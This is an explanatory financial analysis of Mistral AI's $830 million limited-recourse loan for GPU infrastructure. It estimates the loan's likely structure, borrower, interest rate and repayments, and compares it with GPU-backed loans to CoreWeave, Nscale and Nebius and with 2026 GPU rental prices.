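Besides the loan's size and purpose, three of its terms are public. It has two tranches, or parts, of about $720 million and €94 million. The banks have limited recourse to Mistral, and lawyers on both sides worked on hedging, which protects a borrower against changes in interest or exchange rates. The interest rate, the repayment dates and the borrower's legal identity are not public. Loans to single projects are structured in much the same way everywhere, so the usual structure and a few assumptions give a fair idea of how this one works and what it might cost.

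### The documented terms

The two tranches Gide disclosed add up to roughly Mistral's total of $830 million. At about $1.15 to the euro, the rate Laurent used on the day of the announcement, the €94 million tranche was worth $108 million, or about 13% of the loan. Adding the $720 million tranche brings the total to $828 million.

Linklaters calls the loan "limited recourse." Gide's announcement doesn't use the term, but Linklaters acted for the banks and is unlikely to have mislabeled the main restriction on its clients' claims.

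Gide listed a partner and a consultant who worked on hedging for the loan. Linklaters listed three people who worked on "OTC derivative aspects", meaning financial contracts that a bank negotiates privately with a customer rather than trading on an exchange. With five specialists involved, hedging was probably a substantial part of the deal, but neither firm said which risks Mistral hedged.

Mistral and its lenders have not published:

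- the interest rate, whether it is fixed, and the banks' fees
- the final repayment date and the schedule of payments
- the company that borrowed the money
- the assets and contracts it pledged to the banks
- any guarantee from Mistral
- the amount of its own money that Mistral put in
- how much of the loan Mistral has drawn so far

Lenders to a project often release money in installments as equipment arrives. Laurent reported in March that Mistral had finalized the $830 million loan, but the company may receive the money over several months.

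Some of these details may become public. France has a public register of pledges over movable goods, and an entry there could show which Mistral company pledged the GPUs and to whom. The group's 2026 accounts may give the repayment dates.

### Which company borrowed?

The borrower in a limited-recourse loan is usually a project company, which the parent creates to own one project and do no other business. CoreWeave, for example, took out a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 through a financing subsidiary, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

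Mistral set up at least one company of this kind shortly before its loan. BODACC, the official bulletin where France publishes company registrations, lists Mistral Compute 9 in *Annonce n° 1957* (2026). The company has a single shareholder and a share capital of €1, and it began business on 19 January 2026 with Mensch as its president. Its registered purpose is to buy, lease, install and maintain AI computing equipment, including GPUs, and to sell cloud services. On 18 March, twelve days before Mistral announced the loan, BODACC's *Annonce n° 1613* (2026) reported that another company, Mistral Compute Holding, had replaced Mensch as president.

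All this would suit a project company. The purpose is narrow and close to Linklaters' description of what the banks financed. The share capital is tiny, but the parent can add money later by lending to the company or buying more shares. Loans like this often involve a holding company, because it can pledge its shares in the project company to the banks.

Still, neither notice mentions a loan, a bank or Bruyères-le-Châtel. The number 9 suggests that Mistral created a series of these companies, perhaps one for each site or batch of equipment, and any of them could be the borrower. Mistral Compute 9 also did not yet exist when GB300s began to arrive in December 2025. If those machines are part of the financed order, another Mistral company must have bought them first, then sold them or transferred the contract.

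The borrower could also be Mistral AI itself. Gide wrote that the banks made the money available "to Mistral AI", which may mean the parent company or be shorthand for the group. The EIB is considering a later GPU project, which it describes as a "project financing", and names the parent, Mistral AI SAS, as the promoter. But a promoter is the company behind a project, so the EIB could still lend to a subsidiary.

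Who the borrower is would matter most in a bankruptcy. If a separate company owns the GPUs, Mistral's other creditors generally cannot claim them, and the GPU business could keep running while a court dealt with the parent. If Mistral AI is the borrower, the limit on recourse is only a contractual promise by the banks to claim against certain assets. Mistral AI would then own the GPUs along with its other assets, and the banks would depend on their collateral pledge to be paid ahead of other creditors.

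### How customers' payments reach the banks

In a typical loan of this kind, the project company buys the GPUs, leases space for them and signs contracts with the customers who will use them. The owner pays part of the cost, so that it loses money before the banks do. Assuming for illustration that the seven banks covered 75% of the cost, the project would have cost about $1.1 billion and Mistral would have contributed about $277 million.

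The project company then earns money by selling GPU capacity. Customers pay into a bank account that the project company cannot use freely. The loan agreement fixes the order in which money leaves this account, which bankers call a waterfall:

1. Operating costs, such as rent, electricity, repairs, insurance, staff and taxes.
2. Debt service, which is the interest and principal due in the period, along with any payments on hedges.
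3. Reserves, which cover later shortfalls or large repairs.
4. The owner, which may take what is left if the project meets the banks' tests.

Banks let the borrower pay operating costs first because GPUs earn nothing without electricity or a building. They make the parent company wait until last for its share because money is hard to recover once the parent has it, especially when recourse is limited.

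The main test is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after operating costs divided by the debt service for the same period. A ratio of 1 means that the project earns exactly enough to pay the banks. In an invented example, customers pay $330 million in a year, operating costs are $70 million and debt service is $202 million, the yearly payment if the loan ran for five years at 7%. That leaves $260 million to cover debt service, so the ratio is 1.29. The company then has $58 million for reserves and its owner.

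If revenue fell by 10% and costs stayed the same, the available cash would drop to $227 million and the ratio to 1.12. The project could still pay the banks in full, but many loan agreements block payments to the owner when the ratio falls below a set level, such as 1.15. Under such a term, the cash would stay in the project's accounts. If revenue fell by 20%, the available cash would be $194 million, about $8 million less than the debt service due, and the company would draw the difference from its reserve. Project lenders often require a reserve equal to six months of debt service, which here would be $101 million.

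Banks also use the ratio to decide how much to lend. They divide the project's forecast annual cash flow by the ratio they require, then work out how large a loan that amount could repay. With $260 million a year available and a required ratio of 1.3, the project could afford $200 million a year in debt service, which would support a loan of about $820 million over five years at 7%. If the banks trusted the forecast less and required a ratio of 1.5, they would lend only about $711 million on the same cash flow.

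So the forecast matters more than the price of the hardware, and the forecast depends on the contracts. Banks prefer offtake contracts, in which customers commit in advance to buy capacity, especially "take-or-pay" contracts, which require payment whether or not the customer uses the capacity. *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a briefing on such loans by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, warned that a long contract is not enough if the customer can easily terminate it.

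The operator has to deliver GPU capacity every hour, and customers usually get a discount, called a service credit, when the service fails. *GPU infrastructure*, a July 2026 briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, pointed out that these credits can reduce the income from a contract that seems to guarantee payment. If a customer committed to $100 million a year but could earn credits of up to 15% for outages, a cautious bank would count on $85 million. Repeated outages may also give the customer a right to end the contract. According to Clifford Chance, lenders increasingly ask for live performance data so that they can reduce their exposure before customers stop paying.

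Mistral plans to use some of the GPUs itself. If a project company owns them, it would normally charge Mistral for that use under an internal contract. The banks would then rely on Mistral's ability to pay, which comes from its software sales and its shareholders' money. Much of the repayment can therefore depend on the parent company even if the loan is legally limited-recourse. The larger the share of GPUs Mistral uses itself, rather than renting to outside customers, the more repayment would depend on Mistral.

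### What the banks can claim if payments stop

Lenders take security, which gives them the right to sell particular assets and be repaid from the proceeds before other creditors. In a GPU loan, they usually want security over the machines and the project company's bank accounts, customer contracts and shares.

GPUs are awkward collateral. After a default, the banks would have to find a buyer for liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne. If a shortage of customers caused the default, other GPU owners would probably be short of customers too, and resale prices would be low. Clifford Chance called security over the hardware "belt and braces", meaning extra protection on top of the contracts.

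A pledge of the project company's shares is often more useful. The banks could sell the company and transfer the machines, lease and customer contracts together, without switching anything off. A buyer should pay more for a working business than for the same racks in a warehouse.

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argued that the asset worth investing in is the whole system around the GPUs, including the site's power and cooling. Mistral cannot pledge Eclairion's site, so the banks could at most have taken rights under the lease.

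To protect those rights, lenders sign direct agreements with the landlord and the main customers. These agreements typically require a landlord to tell the banks before it ends the lease over unpaid rent, and to give them time to pay the arrears (a "right to cure"). The banks may also have a right to step in and appoint someone else to run the project while the contracts stay in force. Without such an agreement, Eclairion could end the lease if the tenant stopped paying, and the banks would have to move 192 racks to another data center before the racks could earn any revenue.

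Stepping in would be difficult for the banks. A new operator would need engineers who could run a cluster of 13,800 GPUs, and access to customers' data and the software that manages the machines. Mistral wrote some of that software. If the parent company owns it and fails along with the project, the banks would need a license that remains valid. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner listed access to software and data among the rights that lenders need to secure in advance.

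French law could also slow the banks down. A court can suspend creditors' claims while it tries to rescue an insolvent company, and the GPUs would lose value while the banks waited.

For these reasons, banks usually try other remedies before they seize anything. The reserve covers the first missed payments. The owner may then put in more money, or the banks may agree to a longer repayment schedule. The banks are likely to sell the company or the equipment only if they think the project can't recover under its current owner.

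### What does "limited" leave to Mistral?

In a non-recourse loan, lenders can claim only against the project. A limited-recourse loan also gives them some claims against the parent. Most often, the parent promises to cover cost overruns until the equipment is installed and working, or guarantees part of the debt up to a fixed sum. It may also guarantee that the project company will perform its contracts. Clifford Chance reported that companies give such guarantees in GPU deals, and that some manufacturers guarantee part of customers' payments.

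The difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the project failed with $366 million still owed and the banks sold the GPUs for $200 million, they would be $166 million short. With full recourse, they could claim all of that from Mistral. With a guarantee capped at $50 million, they would collect $50 million and lose $116 million. With no recourse, they would lose the full $166 million. Only the guarantee case is limited recourse as Linklaters used the term, and the cap could have been much higher or lower than $50 million.

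The restriction may also change over time. Banks often accept more risk once a project is running, so Mistral may have fully guaranteed the loan during installation, with the guarantee ending once the cluster passed its tests. Such a guarantee would make sense at this site, where commissioning had already taken months longer than planned.

Even with no guarantee, Mistral would have strong reasons to keep paying. If it defaulted, it would lose the money it had put in and the GPUs it uses to train its models, and banks would be reluctant to finance the rest of its planned 200 MW. Mistral might well rescue a struggling project that it had no legal duty to support, and the banks probably took that into account.

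Even with limited recourse, the loan would normally appear in Mistral's consolidated accounts, because a parent includes the debts of the companies it controls. Investors who value the group will therefore still count it.

The table compares the features of a typical loan with what is public about Mistral's.

| Typical feature | Status for Mistral's loan |
|---|---|
| Limited recourse to the parent | Confirmed by Linklaters; the limits are undisclosed |
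| Separate project company | Unconfirmed; Mistral has at least one suitable subsidiary |
| Customers pay into controlled accounts | Undisclosed |
| Pledge over GPUs, contracts and shares | Undisclosed |
| Minimum coverage ratio and cash reserve | Undisclosed |
| Right to cure and to step in | Undisclosed |
| Take-or-pay customer contracts | Undisclosed |
| Hedging | Lawyers on both sides worked on it; the contracts are undisclosed |

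The loan probably has most of the undisclosed features, because seven banks would be unlikely to give up claims on the parent company without controlling the project's cash and holding security over its assets. The customer contracts are much less certain, because Mistral might have persuaded the banks to rely on its own use of the GPUs instead.

### Why are there two currencies?

The simplest explanation for the two tranches is that Mistral has costs in both currencies. Nvidia prices its hardware in dollars, while installation, local staff and Eclairion's rent are paid in euros. If the whole dollar tranche went on GPUs, it would cover about $52,200 per GPU. The €94 million would then pay for work at the site and some of the running costs that Linklaters mentioned.

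Another explanation is that the lenders preferred different currencies. La Banque Postale, for instance, takes most of its deposits in euros, while large international banks such as MUFG and HSBC can easily lend dollars. Both explanations could be true, and neither law firm has given a reason.

Borrowing in dollars to match the GPU bills helps only with the initial purchase. Mistral will repay the loan over years, and its European customers probably pay mostly in euros. It could have borrowed everything in euros, changed most of the money into dollars to buy the hardware, and avoided currency risk on the repayments. The large dollar tranche suggests either that dollars were cheaper or easier to borrow, or that Mistral expected some income in dollars, perhaps from the capacity it agreed to make available to Nvidia.

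If Mistral has no dollar income or hedge, a weaker euro would make the debt more expensive. At 7% over five years, the $720 million tranche would cost about $176 million a year. That is €153 million at $1.15 to the euro, but €167 million if the euro fell to $1.05, so Mistral would need about €14 million more a year from the same customers.

A currency hedge removes this uncertainty. In the simplest kind, a forward contract, Mistral agrees with a bank to buy a certain number of dollars on each repayment date at a fixed price in euros. Mistral then pays that price even if the euro falls, but it can't benefit if the euro rises.

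Rising interest rates are a separate risk. Banks usually lend to projects at a floating rate, which is a market benchmark plus a fixed margin. The benchmark for dollar loans is typically SOFR, and for euro loans it is Euribor, the rate at which banks in the euro area lend to one another. If the benchmark were 4% and the margin 3%, Mistral would pay 7%. If the benchmark then rose to 6%, Mistral would pay 9%, adding $16.6 million a year in interest on $830 million.

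To avoid this, a borrower can sign an interest-rate swap. Mistral would pay a bank a fixed 4% on the amount it owed and receive the benchmark rate in return. With the benchmark at 6%, it would pay its lenders 9%, receive 6% from the swap and pay 4% on it, for a total cost of 7%. With the benchmark at 2%, it would pay its lenders 5% and a net 2% on the swap, for the same total. The swap makes the payments predictable, which also helps the banks, since an unexpected rise in interest would lower the coverage ratio.

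A fixed-rate loan needs no such swap, so the lawyers' work on hedging is weak evidence that at least part of Mistral's loan has a floating rate. That work could, however, have covered only currency hedges.

If Mistral repaid the loan early, it would have to end the swap at its market value, and it would owe money if interest rates had fallen. Banks that provide such hedges usually share the lenders' security, so in a default, money owed on the swap could reduce what the lenders recover.

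### What might the repayments cost?

The calculation below assumes that Mistral borrowed $830 million for five years at 7%, with equal payments at the end of each year. It treats the whole loan as dollars and ignores fees. The rate is plausible, since the GPU cloud company Lambda paid a fixed 6.78% on a GPU loan in October 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026). Mistral may have had to pay more, because Lambda had an investment-grade rating and contracts with strong customers.

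The formula for the yearly payment is:

payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

With these assumptions, Mistral would pay about $202 million a year. Over five years that comes to $1,012 million, of which $182 million is interest. The payment stays the same, but the share that goes to interest shrinks as Mistral repays the principal.

| Year | Interest | Principal | Still owed at year-end | Owed per GPU |
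|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $58m | $144m | $686m | $49,700 |
| 2 | $48m | $154m | $531m | $38,500 |
| 3 | $37m | $165m | $366m | $26,500 |
| 4 | $26m | $177m | $189m | $13,700 |
| 5 | $13m | $189m | $0 | $0 |

The last column helps in judging the banks' security. If the project failed after two years, each GPU would have to sell for at least $38,500, after the costs of removing and selling it, for the banks to recover everything they were owed from the hardware. Any cash in reserve or guarantee from Mistral would lower that figure.

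Dividing the yearly payment by the available GPU-hours gives a figure to compare with GPU rental prices. The 13,800 GPUs provide about 121 million GPU-hours a year, so $202 million comes to $1.67 per GPU-hour if customers pay for every hour. If they pay for only 80% of the hours, each paid hour has to bring in $2.09. These amounts cover only interest and principal, not electricity, rent or staff, and the banks would also want a margin of safety. With a coverage ratio of 1.3, the project would need $2.72 per paid hour after operating costs at 80% use.

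A different length or interest rate would change the result:

| Assumed terms | Yearly payment | Per GPU-hour at full use | Per GPU-hour at 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years at 5% | $192m | $1.59 | $1.98 |
| 5 years at 7% | $202m | $1.67 | $2.09 |
| 5 years at 9% | $213m | $1.77 | $2.21 |
| 4 years at 7% | $245m | $2.03 | $2.53 |
| 3 years at 7% | $316m | $2.62 | $3.27 |
| 3 years at 9% | $328m | $2.71 | $3.39 |

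The length of the loan affects Mistral's annual payments far more than the interest rate does. Raising the rate by one percentage point adds about $5 million a year to the payments on a five-year loan, and doubling it to 14% adds about $39 million. Shortening the loan to four years adds $43 million. A borrower without a credit rating could pay 9% or more. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported high interest rates and nervous lenders for an AI project in Norway that October, although the market may have been friendlier in March. Even so, a high rate would hurt Mistral less than having to repay the loan in three years.

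Banks have good reason to want a short loan, because they don't know how long the GPUs will earn enough to repay it. They can also ask for larger payments early on. If Mistral repaid $166 million of principal each year instead of making equal total payments, it would pay $224 million in the first year and $178 million in the last. That schedule would suit a project whose rental income falls as newer GPUs come out. If the banks instead let Mistral leave a quarter of the principal until the end, the yearly payments would drop to $166 million, with another $208 million due on the final date. Mistral would have to cover that final sum with savings, a new loan or the sale of the GPUs.

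Delays are also expensive, because a fully drawn loan at 7% accrues about $4.8 million in interest a month even before the GPUs generate any revenue. If the GB300s took seven months to enter production, as the GB200s did, the interest would reach about $34 million. Lenders commonly allow for this by postponing the first repayment of principal and adding the early interest to the loan, but Mistral would still owe the money.

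The customers' contracts may also be shorter than the loan. The contracts behind CoreWeave's August loan last about three years on average, while the loan runs for about five, according to Global Data Center Hub. If Mistral had three-year contracts and a five-year loan at 7%, it would still owe $366 million when the contracts ended. To repay that by renting out the GPUs again, after three years of use, it would have to charge at least $1.67 an hour for each, plus operating costs, and more if some stood idle.

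## How does it compare with other loans against GPUs?

Other companies' loans suggest that Mistral pays about 7% to 9% a year on the dollar tranche and has around five years to repay it. The price of a GPU loan depends mainly on who has promised to pay for the GPUs, and little is known about that in Mistral's case. CoreWeave is the best comparison because it has taken out at least eight such loans since 2023 and files their main terms with the US securities regulator.

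### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave uses delayed-draw term loans, or DDTLs. The lenders commit a total sum when they sign, and CoreWeave draws the money in installments as it buys equipment. It numbers the loans, starting with DDTL 1.0 in 2023. Each loan goes to a subsidiary that holds the equipment and the contracts for particular customers.

In its quarterly report for January to March, CoreWeave (2026) listed each loan's effective interest rate, which includes the lenders' fees spread over the life of the loan. The rate was 15% on DDTL 1.0, 11% on DDTL 2.0, 9% on DDTL 2.1 and 3.0, and 7% on DDTL 4.0.

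CoreWeave signed DDTL 4.0 on 30 March 2026, the day Mistral announced its own loan. Lenders committed $8.5 billion. About $4.5 billion of that has a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR. The rest has a fixed rate of 2 percentage points above US government bonds, or about 5.9% in total according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Moody's rated the loan A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Both ratings are several steps above the lowest investment grade.

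CoreWeave's loan is structured much like a typical limited-recourse loan. The subsidiary pledged nearly all its assets, and its direct parent pledged the subsidiary's shares. Lenders have no claim on CoreWeave itself except through narrow guarantees, which in such loans usually cover misconduct such as fraud. The subsidiary must hold enough cash for about three months of debt service and operating costs. It must also hedge at least 95% of its expected floating-rate borrowing and some of its power costs, so the hedging Mistral's lawyers worked on may cover electricity prices as well as interest and exchange rates.

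CoreWeave recorded $142 million in financing costs for DDTL 4.0, or 1.7% of the loan. The same percentage of Mistral's loan would be about $14 million.

### Why did CoreWeave's borrowing cost change?

The effective rates in the quarterly report all apply to the same date, so a fall in benchmark rates cannot explain the gap between 15% and 7%. Differences between the customers explain much of it. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared seven of the loan agreements and found that terms varied widely even within DDTL 2.0. Lenders financed 90% of the equipment's cost on the investment-grade part but only 60% on the rest, where they charged 13 percentage points above SOFR.

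The same pattern continued after March 2026. CoreWeave withholds the name of the customer behind DDTL 4.0 in its filings, but news reports name Meta, which has an investment-grade rating. DDTL 5.0 followed in May, for contracts with two large customers that CoreWeave described as "non-investment grade". Its interest rate was 4.50 percentage points above SOFR, twice the margin on DDTL 4.0. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the parent company fully guaranteed DDTL 5.0, which it had not done for DDTL 4.0. Lenders evidently valued a contract with Meta more than a guarantee from CoreWeave, whose own credit rating is below investment grade.

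Contract length also affects the price. In August, CoreWeave (2026) closed DDTL 5.5 at 5.50 points above SOFR. It had the same ratings as DDTL 5.0, Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch, but cost a point more. On average, its customer contracts end about two years before the loan, so lenders depend on CoreWeave renting out the GPUs again at a good price. Lenders probably charged the extra point mostly for that risk, though the market may also have weakened over the summer.

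Borrowing against GPUs seems to have become more expensive by the end of the year. In December, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years, again against GPUs for a Meta contract and with an investment-grade rating. It paid 3 points above the benchmark and received 98.75 cents for each dollar it must repay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The margin was 0.75 points higher than in March, although investors had offered more than $10 billion. By December, CoreWeave's debts had reached about $42.7 billion, and the cost of insuring against its default had more than doubled since June.

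Its borrowing cost fell between 2023 and March 2026 because its customers became stronger and more lenders entered the market. It then varied with the contracts behind each loan. Lambda's 6.78% loan fits this explanation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* that Lambda had also raised about $1 billion in August for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease.

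Lenders still face the risk that the operator fails to deliver, even when the customer has strong credit. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *CoreWeave* that customers owe the money only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity. If CoreWeave fell far behind schedule, Meta's excellent credit would be of limited use to the lenders.

### Nscale and Nebius

On 12 February 2026, about six weeks before Mistral announced its loan, the London-based GPU cloud company Nscale announced a $1.4 billion delayed-draw loan for GPU clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK (Nscale, 2026). Funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the lending, with support from other asset managers and some banks. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* reported that the GPUs would serve customers that had already signed contracts. The interest rate and maturity are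 not known.

Nebius, a GPU cloud company based in Amsterdam, took out a loan much closer in size to Mistral's. It borrowed $775 million in July 2026 at 2.50 percentage points above SOFR, repayable by 2030, according to *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (Stanciuc, 2026). That rate is only a quarter of a point more than CoreWeave paid on DDTL 4.0.

Nebius's installed GPUs and signed contracts help explain its low rate. Lenders took little risk that the project would start late, and the contracts would supply the cash to repay them. Nebius (2026) said it could borrow the same way against more than $40 billion of contracts. Mistral's GPUs were not yet in service when it announced its loan, and no contract for renting them is public.

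The table lists the loans in date order. "Effective" rates include fees, while the others are margins over a benchmark. For the three oldest CoreWeave loans, the amount is what the company still owed on 31 March 2026.

| Borrower | Date | Amount | What secures the loan | Customer behind it | Rate | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, DDTL 1.0 | 2023 | $1.4bn owed | Equipment and contracts | Not known | 15% effective | March 2028 |
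| CoreWeave, DDTL 2.0 | 2024 | $4.4bn owed | Equipment and contracts | Not known | 11% effective | August 2030 |
| CoreWeave, DDTL 2.1 | 2025 | $3.0bn owed | Equipment and contracts | Reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI | 9% effective | March 2031 |
| CoreWeave, DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6bn | Assets of a subsidiary | OpenAI | SOFR + 4.00 | August 2030 |
| Nscale | February 2026 | $1.4bn | GPUs | Several, under signed contracts | Not known | Not known |
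| CoreWeave, DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5bn | Assets and shares of a subsidiary | Reportedly Meta | SOFR + 2.25, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 |
| **Mistral** | March 2026 | $830m | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; Mistral uses part itself | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| CoreWeave, DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1bn | Assets and shares of a subsidiary; parent guarantee | Two, below investment grade | SOFR + 4.50 | November 2031 |
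| Nebius | July 2026 | $775m | Installed GPUs and contract income | Not known | SOFR + 2.50 | 2030 |
| CoreWeave, DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6bn | Equipment and contracts | Many, on contracts of about three years | SOFR + 5.50 | About five years |
| CoreWeave | December 2026 | $4.35bn | GPUs | Meta | Benchmark + 3.00 | Six years |

### Loans on buildings and loans to companies

Lenders treat a data center's building differently from the computers inside it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data centre financing* (2025), a law firm's guide to the European market, calls them the "shell" and the "core". The shell includes the land, building, power and cooling. Large cloud companies typically rent a shell for 10 to 15 years, and some institutional investors lend against data centers for 20 to 35 years. The core loses value much sooner, so equipment loans usually last no more than five years, and the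 borrower repays all or nearly all of the principal during the loan.

The core of an AI data center costs roughly four times as much as the shell, by the same guide's estimate. Eclairion and its investors paid for the shell at Bruyères-le-Châtel, so Mistral's loan covers the core, which is more expensive and doesn't last as long. Comparing the loan's interest rate with a data center mortgage's would therefore be misleading.

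Repayment of a corporate loan or bond depends on the whole company. Nscale has used all three types of debt. Besides its GPU loan, it arranged $3 billion for data centers in the United States, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. It also has a $900 million revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again without linking the money to a particular cluster.

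A company that investors distrust can borrow against GPUs at a much lower rate than on its ordinary debt if a trusted customer will pay for the GPUs. In March 2026 CoreWeave's ordinary bonds had an effective rate of 10%, against 7% for DDTL 4.0. By December its unsecured bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16%, while the banks were offering investors about 7.6% on the new Meta-backed loan, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026).

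Some secured loans are also too short to be comparable. In October 2026, Nebius arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citi for data centers and GPUs at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, rising to as much as 3.50, according to Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). The loan matures after 364 days, long before the GPUs could earn back their cost, so Nebius will need other money to repay it.

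### Was Mistral's loan the first of its kind in Europe?

Linklaters called Mistral's loan "the first limited recourse financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe". Nscale's European loan against GPUs came earlier and was larger. City AM described the Nscale loan as one of the largest private credit deals tied to AI hardware in Europe, which suggests there had been others.

Norton Rose Fulbright's guide also counts against a broad reading of the claim. In October 2025, five months before Mistral's announcement, it listed GPU equipment loans among the structures the firm's lawyers had worked on or seen in Europe, and gave the loans' usual length. But it did not name any borrowers, and it mentioned limited recourse when discussing loans for whole data centers.

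Linklaters' claim is narrower, and it depends on whether Nscale's lenders could claim against Nscale itself. No public account of the loan settles this. The evidence points both ways:

- Milbank (2026), which advised Nscale, included a partner from its project finance practice in the team. Lawyers in that field often work on limited-recourse loans.
- City AM reported that part of the money would provide "liquidity for future investments". Lenders to a single project usually forbid such uses, so this suggests a looser loan, perhaps with a guarantee from the parent.

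Full guarantees are common in GPU lending. Of the seven CoreWeave agreements that Cape Fear Advisors studied, only DDTL 4.0 had no parent guarantee, although the guarantee on DDTL 3.0 covered just one of its two borrowers. Linklaters is right if Nscale gave its lenders a similar guarantee.

The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. A Clifford Chance partner gave it some support in July 2026, saying that contracts of this type had not existed 18 to 24 months earlier. If so, any earlier limited-recourse deal must have happened within a short period, but it could have gone unnoticed because borrowers don't have to announce private loans. It would be safer to call this "the first publicly known bank loan of its kind in Europe".

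### What terms would fit Mistral?

Mistral most plausibly paid between 3 and 5 percentage points above SOFR on its dollar tranche. CoreWeave paid 2.25 points above SOFR that March with Meta as a customer, and 4.50 points in May with weaker customers. Nothing public suggests that Mistral had a customer contract as strong as CoreWeave's with Meta, so it probably paid more than 2.25 points. It could have paid more than 5 points if its customers had signed only short contracts.

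An earlier loan by two of the banks supports this range. CoreWeave (2025) named MUFG and Crédit Agricole among the lenders for DDTL 3.0, which paid for GPUs that OpenAI would use and cost 4 points above SOFR. They are also the only two Mistral lenders without known ties to Mistral. Eight months later, they had little reason to accept much less from Mistral unless its contracts were better or competition between lenders had increased.

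The fixed rate on DDTL 4.0 implies that US government bonds yielded about 3.9% at the time. Adding a margin of 3 to 5 points to a benchmark of about 4% gives an interest rate of 7% to 9%. At those rates, repaying $830 million in equal annual payments over five years would cost $202 million to $213 million a year, including interest.

Five years is a reasonable guess for the repayment period of Mistral's loan. CoreWeave's newer loans mature five to six years after signing, but part of that time is for installing equipment. DDTL 5.0, for example, runs for five and a half years, and monthly repayments began in November 2026, leaving five years to repay it. DDTL 3.0 allows a little over four years for repayment.

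Lenders financed 60% to 90% of equipment costs in CoreWeave's agreements. If the $830 million loan covered the same share of Mistral's project, the project would cost $920 million to $1.4 billion, of which Mistral would pay about $90 million to $550 million.

Hardware prices give a similar result. If equipment accounts for four-fifths of Huang's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, it costs $40 million to $48 million per megawatt. At 23 to 25 MW, the 13,800 GPUs and their supporting equipment would cost about $920 million to $1.2 billion, and the loan would cover 69% to 90% of that. Both estimates are rough, but they make it unlikely that the banks financed only a third of the cost, as a comparison with the whole 44 MW would suggest.

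The banks probably also required income to exceed debt service by a comfortable margin. DDTL 5.0 requires income of at least 1.35 times debt service, and two of the older CoreWeave loans set repayments so that projected contract income stays at 1.40 times debt service. At those ratios, Mistral would need income of roughly $270 million to $300 million a year after operating costs.

All these estimates assume that Mistral's project works like CoreWeave's, which is only partly true. CoreWeave rents its GPUs to other companies, whereas Mistral uses some of its own. If OpenAI stopped paying CoreWeave, CoreWeave could keep the machines running while it looked for another customer, but if Mistral failed, the banks could lose both a major user of the GPUs and the company that operates them. Lenders would normally charge more for that risk, ask for a guarantee, or lend a smaller share of the cost.

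The credit quality of the other customers could raise or lower the estimate. Mistral sells software to large, financially strong companies, but it is not known how many have committed to renting GPUs, or for how long. Nvidia could be the most important of these customers. Clifford Chance described an arrangement in which Lambda buys Nvidia's chips and Nvidia leases back some of their capacity for its own work. Gide said that Mistral would make capacity available to Nvidia, which may be a similar arrangement. If Nvidia promised to pay for a large part of the cluster for several years, Mistral could have borrowed at rates close to those CoreWeave and Nebius got.

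The banks' ties to Mistral may also have lowered the interest rate, whereas the investment funds that led Nscale's loan lent only for the return. A rate below 7% would therefore not prove that Mistral had customers as reliable as Meta.

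## Why own GPUs instead of renting them?

Owning GPUs costs much less than renting them by the hour, but probably only a little less than renting them on a five-year contract. On the assumptions below, each of Mistral's GB300s costs about $3.38 an hour to own. Comparable GPUs cost about $7 to $18 an hour on demand in October 2026, while a provider might have charged $3.60 to $4.00 on a five-year contract. Cost alone therefore only weakly explains Mistral's decision. Large clusters were also hard to rent in early 2026, and Mistral wanted to sell capacity to European customers looking for an alternative to American cloud providers.

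### What did renting cost in 2026?

Customers rent GPUs either on demand or under contract. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Contract customers commit to a set number of GPUs for months or years, at a price they negotiate in private. Most of the money in the market goes through contracts, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

Few providers post prices for racks of 72 GPUs. In August, Spheron (2026), which rents out GPUs, found an hourly price for the GB200 only at CoreWeave and none for the GB300. The B300 is a useful substitute because it belongs to the same generation as the GB300 but goes into conventional servers that many providers offer. Thunder Compute (2026), another rental company, found on-demand prices for it from $7.10 at the specialist provider Modal to $17.80 at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *B300 Rental Cost in 2026*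 (Narahari, 2026) used a market median of $8.31 for August. By late November the price was $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which shows the cheapest offer for each GPU, listed much lower prices in September. But it listed the GB300 for less than the older GB200, which suggests that these were a few isolated offers. Some may have been spot offers, which are cheaper because the provider can take the GPUs back at short notice.

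| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Kind of price | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $10.50 | CoreWeave's posted price (Spheron) | August |
| GB200 | $6.22 | Cheapest offer (GPUTable) | September |
| GB300 | $4.31 | Cheapest offer (GPUTable) | September |
| B300 | $8.31 | Market median (Narahari) | August |
| B300 | $7.10–$17.80 | On-demand list prices (Thunder Compute) | October |
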